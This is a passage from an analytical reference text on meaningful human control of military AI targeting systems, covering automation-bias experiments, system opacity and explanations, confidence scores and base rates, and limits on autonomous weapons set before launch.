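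This happened in about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates. It was no more frequent under time pressure, but the experts then relied more on the AI and their mistaken estimates were further from the truth. Some of these cases may be unrelated to the advice, because people seldom give exactly the same estimate twice and there was no second unaided round for comparison.

Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and another in which they relied less. Both results make sense, since a hurried person can save time either by accepting the automation's advice unchecked or by ignoring it. A deadline may therefore not always make people defer to automation, although it always leaves less time for checking.

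Advice can also influence people who don't accept it outright. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

WoA = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. An expert who starts at 20 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That would generally be a rational weight for a well-meant and independent adviser, yet people on average move only about 30 per cent of the way. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. The same measure would suit an estimate of how many civilians are in a building, which a reviewer might shade towards the software's figure without noticing that she had done so.

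More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. But greater confidence in the assisted estimates was associated with greater reliance, so a reviewer's stated confidence in an assisted decision does not show that she checked the AI's output.

### The nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined the same question using a military task and a much larger sample. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each sample was representative of the country's adults, except in Russia and China, where it was representative of urban adults.

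Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by a few features, such as tail shape. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then five easier and five harder test rounds. In the test rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds, and the pictures hid some features partly or completely. Each participant gave an answer, received a recommendation from a supposed team member, and could then keep or change the answer.

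The recommendations varied at random by whether they came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether the advice was right or wrong. These combinations make eight conditions. In a ninth, there was no recommendation and the first answer stood.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They did so more often in harder rounds and when the adviser was labelled fully tested. A tested human was more persuasive than a tested algorithm, but among untested advisers the algorithm was more persuasive. The testing label made a large difference only to participants who already had above-average trust in AI. Participants who had got every practice round right changed their answers on AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those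 who had got none right.

Horowitz and Kahn focused on what they call AI background, an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. When people received AI advice, their predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent further up, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On this view, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some background trust it too much, and people with a lot of background rely on it about as much as they should.

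The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The 16 per cent comes from a fitted curve, and the published coefficients give that value only at an index score of 1. Nobody scored above about 0.9, where the curve gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for beginners. The raw averages fall after the middle of the index, so the hump may be real, but the experiment gives little reason to think experts rely on AI less than beginners do.

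Most participants were also bad at the task. They got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has been extensively tested. About half of the advice was right, so a changed answer was often an improvement. The 23 per cent measures reliance but doesn't show how much of it was over-reliance. Participants who did poorly in practice provide better evidence of good calibration. When they changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, the change was for the better about 50 per cent of the time among those with little AI background, rising to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most.

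### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 took part for a small bonus on their marks. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public group. They also knew more about AI and were more enthusiastic about its uses, but they were less convinced that it is more accurate than people. They changed their answers in 14 per cent of the rounds with advice, compared with 23 per cent for the public group.

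To count errors, Kahn and colleagues used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted chance of following advice when it is wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

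The percentages in the last row are about twice those for following wrong advice because they have a different denominator. The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The regression behind the last row uses only the 870 rounds with wrong advice across both groups and adjusts for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same result. If half the advice was wrong, the public followed wrong advice in 143 of 796 such rounds, or 18 per cent, and the cadets in 20 of 258, or 8 per cent. These higher figures are the relevant ones for an armed force that wants to know how often a reviewer will follow a wrong recommendation. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets, do not overlap.

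Kahn and colleagues found that both groups rejected correct advice at similar rates, and concluded that whatever makes cadets less prone to automation bias does not make them less averse to algorithms. This conclusion is doubtful. If half of the advice was correct, both groups "rejected" correct advice in about 90 per cent of the rounds in which they received it, so the count must include many participants whose first answer was already right and who kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

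A rough correction gives a different result, in which the cadets handled both correct and wrong advice better than the public. It assumes that first answers were as accurate as in practice. The cadets would then have had about 59 wrong first answers that correct advice contradicted, and they corrected 29 of these, or about half. The public would have had about 382 and corrected 78, or a fifth. Cadets would have abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice about 10 per cent of the time, and members of the public about 35 per cent. These are only estimates, because first answers under time pressure were probably less accurate than in practice, but the original records would allow an exact calculation.

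### What the comparison cannot show

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The surveys were also three years apart, and AI tools became far more common in that time. Once the regression controlled for participants' group, AI background had no significant effect on errors. This is some evidence against lessons about AI as the explanation, but military training, selection and the date of the survey could still explain the difference.

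The cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer for an adviser labelled fully tested as for one labelled untested, while the label made little difference to the public group. Kahn and colleagues consider this confidence justified. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but the tested advisers in this experiment were wrong as often as the others, so the cadets were responding only to the label.

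Identifying an aircraft in a still picture also differs greatly from targeting. Nobody could die from a wrong answer, no other decisions were waiting and no superior wanted a result. Most importantly, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The duty officer in the command post sees the software's recommendation first and may never form her own view. The experiment may therefore understate how often officers like her follow wrong advice.

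The study also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could correct themselves only after receiving a recommendation. People who supervise an autonomous weapon with a veto are especially prone to these errors, since the weapon may attack without flagging anything unusual. The evidence on automation bias is therefore weakest for systems in which people have the least to do.

### Soldiers who distrusted or ignored the software

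*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments using a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

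Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. More detailed information removed the difference. He says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

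A comparison of this kind shows whether people defer more to software than to officers, but not whether they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Someone who trusts officers too easily could trust software slightly less and still approve many wrong targets. The result does count against the idea that people trust a target more because a computer produced it.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 Australian officer cadets control of a simulated remote weapon that protected a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a camera. The cadet had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of object-recognition software, and others had none.

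The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, though with 81 participants the study could have missed a small effect. Dobos and colleagues think that the cadets trusted their own eyes. This is plausible, because a cadet who can see a camera in a man's hand does not need a label to identify it. The duty officer has a four-day-old satellite picture and cannot check the label in the same way. If Dobos and colleagues are right, people should rely more on software when they have fewer ways to check it.

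Another concern is moral deskilling, in which soldiers who leave hard choices to software lose the ability to make them. The argument is that moral judgement weakens without practice. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require following the same people over months or years.

### Does automation bias make human approval worthless?

Several critics argue that human approval offers little protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) states that human-on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions" and names automation bias as one cause. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, warns that a human approver can create an illusion of legitimacy. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, predicts that people working at machine speed will defer too much to AI and have at best an illusion of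 control.

The strong version of the argument has three premises:

1. People accept the targets that a computer suggests, whether the suggestions are right or wrong.
2. Someone who accepts right and wrong suggestions alike is not checking them.
3. An approval that involves no checking protects nobody.

It follows that human approval of a computer's targets protects nobody.

Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, supports the first premise with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between automatic and deliberative reasoning. Automatic reasoning favours uncritical acceptance, so an operator who relied on it alone would be highly likely to accept a suggested target. This is a good reason to expect some automation bias, but how much depends on how often people stop to deliberate, which only experiments can show.

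The experiments contradict the premise as it stands. West Point cadets followed about 8 per cent of the wrong advice they received, the labels had no visible effect on Australian cadets, and Israeli personnel were harder to convince when the information came from software. Good evidence supports a weaker premise, that people accept some wrong suggestions they would otherwise have rejected. But the conclusion does not follow from it, because a reviewer who lets some errors through may still catch others.

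The second premise is sound, but it applies equally to a reviewer who rejects everything. The third leaves out how an approval step protects people when nobody answers, which can save lives even if the reviewer's judgement is worth little.

Shereshevsky's experiment and the others do not show that reviewers in the duty officer's position would do more than rubber-stamp the software's output. She has not formed her own view, cannot inspect the evidence and has eleven more entries waiting. Her software may also have been right for weeks. None of the experiments combined these circumstances, and each could plausibly bring her closer to the first premise. Shereshevsky is still right to object that legal and ethical scholars often assume without evidence that human review is a rubber stamp.

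### Training, answering first and explanations

Kahn and colleagues favour training as a remedy, and the cadets' results are compatible with that view. Parasuraman and Manzey's earlier conclusion counts against it. An armed force could test whether training works by giving a randomly chosen half of its new operators practice with software that makes mistakes, then testing all of them some months later. The test should include events that the software fails to flag, because operators who have learned to question its recommendations can still miss these. It should also include correct advice, to check whether training has merely made operators suspicious and so replaced automation bias with aversion.

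People who have to answer before they see the machine's advice have a judgement of their own to defend. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Answering first is easy to arrange when the task is to classify an object already on the screen, but harder when the software has chosen the object, because a building's appearance on a target list is itself a recommendation. Commanders can partly solve this by showing the officer the raw picture and hiding the label and confidence score until she has recorded what she sees. This takes time, and a commander who introduces it without reducing the number of entries each officer reviews per hour will probably get hasty first answers.

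Explanations have a less predictable effect. *Black Box Warfare* found that they reduced algorithm aversion and, according to its abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. Reviewers with less aversion approve more recommendations, which is an improvement only if the additional approvals are of correct targets. According to the 2025 review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A fair test would show reviewers both correct and wrong recommendations, with and without the explanation, and measure whether the explanation widens the gap between the approval rates for correct and wrong recommendations. If both rates rise by the same amount, the explanation has made the software more persuasive without improving reviewers' judgement.

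## What the operator can know about the system and the target

A reviewer with enough time and a balanced attitude to the software still needs information to judge a target. Four kinds of knowledge can help. The duty officer in the command post might know how the software works, for example that it compares satellite pictures with earlier pictures of rocket stores. She might know how it behaves in this city, where it may often confuse bakeries with workshops, and how far to trust the output on her screen, which could come from a blurred picture. She might also know about the building itself, from a drone overhead or a telephone call to somebody in the street.

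Knowledge of the target can partly replace knowledge of the software. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which security staff use identification software whose workings they cannot see. The software flags an unarmed man as a threat, but the staff see on video that he has no weapon and leave him alone. If the same software ran in an autonomous weapon, the commander would depend almost entirely on knowing in advance how it behaves in the place where the weapon is used.

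Understanding the software does little to make up for not knowing the target. On 28 February 2026, the bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that American investigators had found the United States responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises Los Angeles Times reporting that points to ageing target databases and an overlooked note that the building was a school. Critics blamed over-reliance on AI, but that remains unproven. If the database was at fault, officers using a program they fully understood could have made the same mistake, because the program would have used the same record.

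### Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability

Discussions of military AI often use "transparency" to cover several properties of a system. The paper *Through a Glass, Darkly* lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability among the dimensions of transparency. States disagree about which of these to require. The table gives working definitions of four properties that affect what an operator can know, each with an example of a system that has that property but lacks another.

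| Property | Meaning | One without another |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | A person can tell in advance what the system will do in given conditions | A program labels every tractor as a tank. Its users can predict the error, but the program is unreliable. |
| Reliability | The system does its task correctly in a high share of cases, under stated conditions | A neural network recognises 98 of 100 missile launchers in tests, but nobody can explain how. |
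| Traceability | People can reconstruct afterwards which data, software version, settings and users led to an output | A log records the picture, the version and the officer who approved the target. The network's score remains unexplained. |
| Explainability | Someone can describe, in terms people understand, how the system got from input to output | A rule flags any lorry that leaves a depot at night. Anyone can explain the rule, but without a log nobody can trace which sighting set off an alert. |

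Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, argues that AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. Both are desirable, but they help different people. The duty officer, who has about a minute to decide, would benefit from knowing that the software is usually wrong about buildings with metal roofs, even if nobody can explain why. An investigator a month later will want the log and the explanation.

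Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes a similar distinction. In her account, explainability concerns what the machine has already done, whereas a transparent display helps the operator understand what it is doing now. She considers the display arguably more valuable during an operation, although explanations can improve the operator's understanding for next time.

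The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as Puscas quotes it, required "traceable feedback on system status". The 2023 version, quoted by Wood (2026), uses "transparent feedback" instead. Neither phrase makes clear whether the operator should be told how far to trust a particular output.

### How people lose knowledge of a system

In conventional software, programmers write the rules. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a missile-warning tool that applies a short list of criteria such as size, speed and altitude. Anyone who has the list can check it. A machine-learning system instead derives a statistical model from thousands or millions of examples. The model may have millions of parameters, each of which amounts to an assumption about what some feature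 of an object means.

Wood and Rebera, drawing on work by Jenna Burrell, distinguish two forms of the resulting opacity. A system is opaque in practice if people could understand it in theory but don't, either because they lack the training or because it has too many connections for anyone to examine. It is opaque in principle if nobody could understand it, for instance because its layers don't correspond to anything people can identify. Wood and Rebera conclude that almost all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. A course in machine learning would therefore remove only part of the duty officer's ignorance.

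An operator also cannot rely on a system's record of good performance to predict how it will behave in conditions unlike its training data. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021) describes an experimental American program for recognising missiles that did well under ideal conditions, but whose performance collapsed when the angle of the sensor changed. Its success rate appeared to be 90 per cent but was really about 25 per cent. An operator could have seen the danger only by knowing the angle of the training images, which few displays would show. Enemies will also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In its observations on Holland Michel's report, the ICRC warns that deceptive behaviour can quickly make training data obsolete.

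An operator's knowledge can also become outdated when the software changes. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within months or weeks, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. If the duty officer has learned over half a year to watch for errors involving bakeries, an update may fix those errors and introduce new ones involving schools, while she keeps checking for the old ones.

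Systems that learn during use are even harder to keep up with. Puscas points out that such a system will learn differently in the field than it did in training, so operators cannot practise on the version they will later use. The operator's understanding, the situation on the ground and the model may all change at once. The ICRC report adds that a shift in performance can be so gradual that operators notice it only after it has led to harm.

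### Assumptions in the data and the target profile

Even a stable system in familiar surroundings depends on assumptions that its users may not know about. Software can count the calls between two telephones exactly, but inferring that the callers belong to the same armed group requires assumptions, including that nobody else uses their telephones. Holland Michel's report describes an American analytics program that used location and telephone data to estimate who belonged to Al Qaeda. The program gave a well-known journalist a higher probability of membership than many actual members. His job took him to the same places as the people he reported on.

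A label can also rest on several weak assumptions. A program might mark a vehicle as hostile because it is moving unusually, has come from a certain district and appeared shortly after an attack nearby. An officer who sees only the word "hostile" cannot tell how many such assumptions the label depends on. People also misidentify targets without software. In Gaza in December 2008, decision makers approved an airstrike on civilians after mistaking their oxygen tanks for rockets. But an officer who doubts a human analyst can ask what the analyst saw.

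An autonomous weapon's target profile that is based on the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle relies on the assumption that anything matching the pattern is a lawful target at the moment of attack. A vehicle whose crew is surrendering may match the pattern perfectly. In that case the sensor has made no error, but the profile does not include the surrender, which is the legally relevant fact.

Operators can lack knowledge about the system or about the target, as two airstrikes show. In June 2015, a strike on a factory for vehicle bombs in Hawijah, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. The computer model that estimated civilian harm did not account for secondary explosions, and its estimate was too low. A military official later said that anyone who knew what the factory made should not have assumed the estimate was accurate. In March 2017, a strike in Mosul caused 105 civilian casualties. The estimate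 again left out a secondary explosion, but this time the analysts did not know that the building might contain explosives. An on-screen warning that the model ignores secondary explosions might have saved lives in Hawijah, but it would probably have done little in Mosul, where the planners needed better information about the building.

### What the display leaves out

Sometimes the system has the information the operator needs but does not present it in a usable form. Puscas attributes the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 partly to a display that made the crew think the aircraft was descending towards the ship when it was moving away. She also blames over-trust in the ship's combat system, whereas Kahn and colleagues use the same incident as an example of distrust. A misleading display could have contributed to the error whether the crew trusted the system too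 much or too little.

Interfaces often omit uncertainty. According to Holland Michel's report, coordinates that American forces often used early in the Iraq war were accurate only to within 100 metres, but a map can show such a position as a precise point. Adding a single number would not solve the problem, because uncertainty about where an object is differs from uncertainty about what it is. The report found no generally accepted standard for showing either kind.

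Systems also commonly omit the alternatives they rejected. A single system might detect a target, estimate its importance, simulate several ways of attacking it and recommend the best. An officer who receives only that plan can decide only whether she trusts the system. She may never learn that a strike at night, when the building is empty, scored almost as well, or that the software nearly classified the rocket store as a bakery.

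Adding all of this to the screen could make matters worse, since a person under time pressure can take in only a limited amount. But Puscas reports that many specialists also reject a simple display, because it hides the complexity without reducing it. Information about the system's uncertainty does seem worth including. She cites studies in which people performed better when they received it, including when they had to take over from the system.

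Another approach is to give the software a smaller task. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Cropsey, a US Air Force official, argues that when the use is narrow, people still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like and can check them. An officer can check a program's count of aircraft on a runway by looking at the runway, but she has no similarly easy way to check its ranking of 500 buildings by military importance.

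### Why a confidence score is not enough

Some designers have proposed showing operators the probability that an object is a lawful target, such as 87 per cent. Puscas asks what an operator should do with such a figure, and whether 87 per cent is enough to attack. The same figure can mean very different things in different places, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose that a classifier detects 90 per cent of lawful targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other objects. The share of its alerts that are right is

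P = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.02(1 − p))

where p is the base rate, the share of all observed objects that are lawful targets. The table applies this to 10,000 objects in each of two places.

| | 1% are lawful targets | 20% are lawful targets |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 100 | 2,000 |
| Other objects | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 1,800 |
| False alerts | 198 | 160 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 31% | 92% |

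The classifier is equally accurate in both places. Most of its alerts are false in the first only because there are so many other objects to misclassify. The software would give an identical lorry the same score in both places, because the score depends on the picture and the training data. An operator who sees only the score therefore cannot tell whether two in three alerts are wrong where she is, or one in twelve.

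Laboratory results can make the score look even better. If the developers tested the classifier on equal numbers of lawful targets and other objects, 98 per cent of its alerts would have been right. A display that presented this figure as the system's confidence would greatly overstate the chance that an alert is right in a city where 1 per cent of objects are targets.

To make 90 per cent of alerts right in that city, engineers would have to cut the rate of false flags from 2 to about 0.1 per cent. A second check would be easier to arrange. If it had the same error rates as the first and the two checks' errors were independent, 95 per cent of the objects that both flagged would be lawful targets. Two programs that analyse the same four-day-old picture would not be independent, and their agreement might add almost no evidence. The ICRC recommends designs that let users compare an output with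 another source. It also considers that relying solely on one output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess the available information.

The score is less informative than the example's calculation suggests, for two reasons. The rates of detection and false flags will also change from place to place, as they did in the Air Force test. And a picture is rarely enough to determine whether a target is lawful, because that also depends on what the object is for and who is nearby.

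A commander who chooses where and when to use an autonomous weapon also determines the base rate, which is the share of objects the weapon encounters that are military targets. A mediocre classifier may do little harm in a stretch of sea that contains mostly enemy warships. On a busy road, most of the vehicles attacked could be civilian even with a much better classifier.

### Whether explanations help people find errors

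An explanation seems the obvious remedy for opacity. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides the remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some lead users to consider the evidence for themselves, and others explain the system or indicate how certain it is. For the duty officer, a fresh picture of the building would belong to the first group, and a sentence about why the software flagged it would belong to the second.

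*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible written explanations without checking whether they are accurate or consistent. It suggests that explanations may help more when a user's trust is low, because they could keep the user from dismissing sound advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, reports that misleading visual cues are often more persuasive than errors in text, and that a wrong picture combined with wrong text can doubly mislead people. People are more likely to question the AI when the picture and the text conflict.

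Other findings are more encouraging. *AI Knows Best?* cites work in which highlighting within the material itself reduced mental effort and helped users judge whether an answer was correct. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites an experiment that highlighted only the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasoning. Users agreed with the AI more often but were less likely to rely on it when they should not have. Both results are possible if the extra agreement was mostly with correct advice.

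These results tentatively suggest that an explanation improves error detection when it directs people to something they can check. If the system outlines the supposed launcher in an image, an officer can see that it is actually a crane. A statement that the activity "is consistent with rocket storage" gives her nothing to look at and may only make her more confident. The tasks differ too much to confirm this, and none involved targets.

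An explanation of a system's output may be wrong. Puscas describes LIME, a popular technique that slightly alters an input, observes how the output changes and lists how much each feature contributed. LIME treats the model as a black box and has sometimes proved unreliable. She also warns that explanations can reinforce a mistaken idea of how a system works, and that reading them adds to the workload in intense operations.

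### Does opacity rule out meaningful control?

Some critics conclude that nobody can control an attack that depends on an opaque system. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* argues that when nobody can reconstruct why an autonomous system selected a target, commanders cannot exercise the reasonable judgement that IHL requires. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the related question of whether a process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Set out in steps, the argument is:

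1. A person has meaningful control over an attack only if they can judge on adequate grounds whether the target is lawful.
2. Someone who relies on a system's output has adequate grounds only if somebody can reconstruct the reasons for that output.
3. Nobody can reconstruct the reasons for the output of an opaque system.
4. Therefore, nobody who relies on an opaque system has meaningful control over the attack.

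The requirement of adequate grounds matches the test this reference uses. Wood and Rebera also largely accept that people cannot reconstruct how modern machine learning works, but they dispute that adequate grounds require this.

They compare the operator to an animal handler, who cannot inspect a dog's reasoning but knows from subtle cues what the dog is doing and what it will probably do next. An operator can similarly "get to know" a system, learning what it can do, in which circumstances, and which signs show that it is near its limits. In his separate article, Wood gives the example of a thermostat that learns to keep a room at a temperature its owner likes. The owner cannot see how it does this but still controls it.

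This is a good reply to the claim about reconstruction. The security staff who looked at the video had excellent grounds for leaving the man alone, although they could not explain the alert. But the comparisons with the handler and the thermostat both involve quick, clear feedback. The thermostat's owner feels the cold and the handler soon sees whether the dog has found anything, whereas the duty officer may never find out what was in the building.

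Wood and Rebera's default is not to deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters, and they would have commanders try simpler systems or human subordinates first. In their view, no one should deploy an opaque system without at least a minimal understanding of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how serious these could be. Those who understand it only a little should set tighter limits on where and when it operates and adopt more cautious rules for decisions.

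The other half of Wood and Rebera's reply concerns practical judgement, which they treat as a resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their example, an enemy is mobilising on land and in the air, and a commander can still make every important decision herself, but she will no longer be able to if the enemy opens another front. She might then hand over some analysis of surveillance data, or let a system engage only incoming missiles and drones, to save her judgement for other decisions. This requires her to be honest about her own limits. Wood and Rebera would withhold opaque systems from commanders who lack the character for that, and have tired commanders wait if they can.

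As a commander nears exhaustion, she has more reason to hand work to the system but is less able to judge whether it suits the task. She would therefore need to learn its weaknesses and decide what limits to place on its use beforehand. Testing would have to supply much of that knowledge. The tests would need to resemble the conditions of use and measure how often the system is wrong about each kind of object. They would have to be repeated after every significant update, because an update can change the system's behavior in ways its users don't expect. The results, especially the failures, would have to reach the people who use the system.

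Wood also assumes that states act in good faith and make a reasonable effort to review whether new weapons are lawful, arguing that no rule would matter to an actor in bad faith. This assumption is fair when asking whether control is possible at all, but it is less helpful to a state that wants to find out whether its own commanders have control, because well-meaning forces can also skip tests or overestimate what they know. Wood and Rebera hold that good judgement cannot be fully reduced to rules, which makes such judgement harder for others to verify.

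The critics' argument becomes more plausible if its second step requires only that the person has good evidence of how the system performs in conditions like these, or knows enough about the target from another source. A person can have this evidence or knowledge even if the system is opaque, but many wartime users of such systems, including the duty officer, will have neither.

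## Limits set before launch and the power to intervene after it

An officer who can see that a target is wrong still needs some way to keep the weapon from attacking it. This power over the outcome is the fourth of the five conditions, and people can exercise it before or after activation. Before activation, a commander can limit what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Afterwards, an operator may be able to stop it if the communications link works and there is time. The duty officer in the command post has this power as long as her "reject" button works. An autonomous weapon can strike without anyone's approval, so power over the outcome depends much more on the limits set before activation.

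*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sorts the available measures into three groups. Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, area of operation, running time and effects, and include fail-safe mechanisms. Controls on the environment keep the weapon and civilians apart. Controls through human-machine interaction allow a person to supervise the weapon and intervene.

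Whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. All three groups of controls reduce that uncertainty or compensate for it. Boulanin and colleagues expect most attacks to need all three, and to rely more on one where another is weak. For example, if a ship's crew has no time to supervise its defences, the limits on the weapon and the surrounding airspace have to be stricter. They based the scheme on existing practice and on a workshop where experts worked through fictional scenarios. They give good reasons for each control, but no figures for how much any of them reduces mistakes.

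### What a commander can limit in advance

The type of target matters because some things are military by nature and others only by use. A warship or an incoming missile will almost certainly still be a military objective in an hour, but a house stops being one when the soldiers inside it leave. People are the hardest case because a combatant can at any moment surrender or be wounded too badly to fight. Boulanin and colleagues therefore think that weapons aimed at people are likely to need close supervision or remote control in all circumstances. A weapon aimed at objects might not need supervision in a few narrow circumstances.

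Area and duration determine how much the weapon will encounter. A larger area contains more objects, and probably more kinds of place, than the commander has examined. During a longer mission, circumstances are more likely to change. The commander can limit the area by fixing the weapon in one spot or programming a boundary into it, and limit the duration by switching it off after, say, an hour. These limits are easy to state and fairly easy to check.

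A weapon can also be limited in how many times it can attack. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area looking for a target, destroy themselves when they strike, so each can attack only once. A gun turret can go on firing until its ammunition runs out. A cap bounds the total harm and requires somebody to decide again before attacks can continue, though it doesn't make any single attack more accurate. A cap on each weapon does little if the commander launches forty single-use weapons at once.

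Commanders can also influence whether civilians are present. At sea and in the air, armed forces declare exclusion zones and warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land they use barriers, signs and voice warnings. These measures can be weak. Fences and warning signs did not protect civilians well enough from landmines, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. A warning helps only those who receive it and have somewhere to go. Boulanin and colleagues add that such measures do not release anyone from the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

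### One order and two levels of risk

A calculation shows how strongly area and duration affect the result. Suppose that a commander orders an autonomous weapon to attack rocket launchers. Objects that resemble a launcher, such as certain lorries, appear at a rate of 0.1 per square kilometre per hour, and the weapon wrongly attacks each with a probability of 0.02. If they appear independently of one another, the chance of at least one wrong attack is

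P = 1 − exp(−0.1 × area × hours × 0.02)

with the area in square kilometres. The product in the brackets, without its minus sign, is the average number of wrong attacks per mission.

| Area | Duration | Average number of lookalikes | Chance of at least one wrong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 1 hour | 1 | 2% |
| 50 km² | 1 hour | 5 | 10% |
| 10 km² | 6 hours | 6 | 11% |
| 50 km² | 6 hours | 30 | 45% |

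In every row, the commander gave one order and used the same weapon and software. Anyone who assessed her agency by counting human decisions would therefore rate it the same at a 2 per cent risk as at a 45 per cent risk. To bring the largest mission's risk back to 2 per cent through engineering alone, developers would have to cut the weapon's error rate from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 1,500.

Limiting the number of attacks also helps. The largest mission has a 12 per cent chance of two or more wrong attacks, and a limit of one attack would make that impossible. The limit would also lower the chance of any wrong attack, because the weapon might use its only attack on a real launcher. If the weapon would otherwise attack a real launcher every two and a half hours on average, the chance of a wrong attack falls from 45 per cent to 19 per cent.

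The formula assumes that the weapon scans the whole area all the time, that the rates stay constant and that errors are independent. It also leaves out lookalikes already there at the start. In practice, errors may well cluster. A weapon that always mistakes one model of lorry for a launcher could make five errors on the day a convoy passes and none for the rest of the month. For the same average number of errors, clustering means that fewer missions have any errors, but those that do cause more damage.

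A commander will also rarely know either rate. A survey of the area could provide the number of lookalikes, and tests in similar surroundings could provide the error rate. If she has neither, she can still shrink the area, which reduces the risk whatever the rates are.

### Changes in the scene

Limits set before launch depend on information about the area, which starts to go out of date immediately. A family may return to a house, or an ambulance may stop beside a launcher. Because some areas change much faster than others, the same time limit can be strict in one place and lax in another. Thirty minutes is short for a stretch of open sea that the commander has just surveyed, but on a street with a market, the information may be out of date in five.

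Boulanin and colleagues therefore argue that where there is a clear risk that events will overturn the planning assumptions, users need to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it during the attack. They conclude that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable environments. "Static" is open to argument, since nobody has fixed how much change is too much, but change is the right variable to consider. A commander should compare the length of the mission with the time in which the relevant facts could change.

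### Whether anyone can still stop the weapon

A "stop" command works only if it arrives in time. The operator has to notice the problem, decide and send the command, and the weapon has to carry it out. Boulanin and colleagues say the delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. If the operator is watching through the weapon's own camera, the picture also reaches her late, so there is a delay in both directions.

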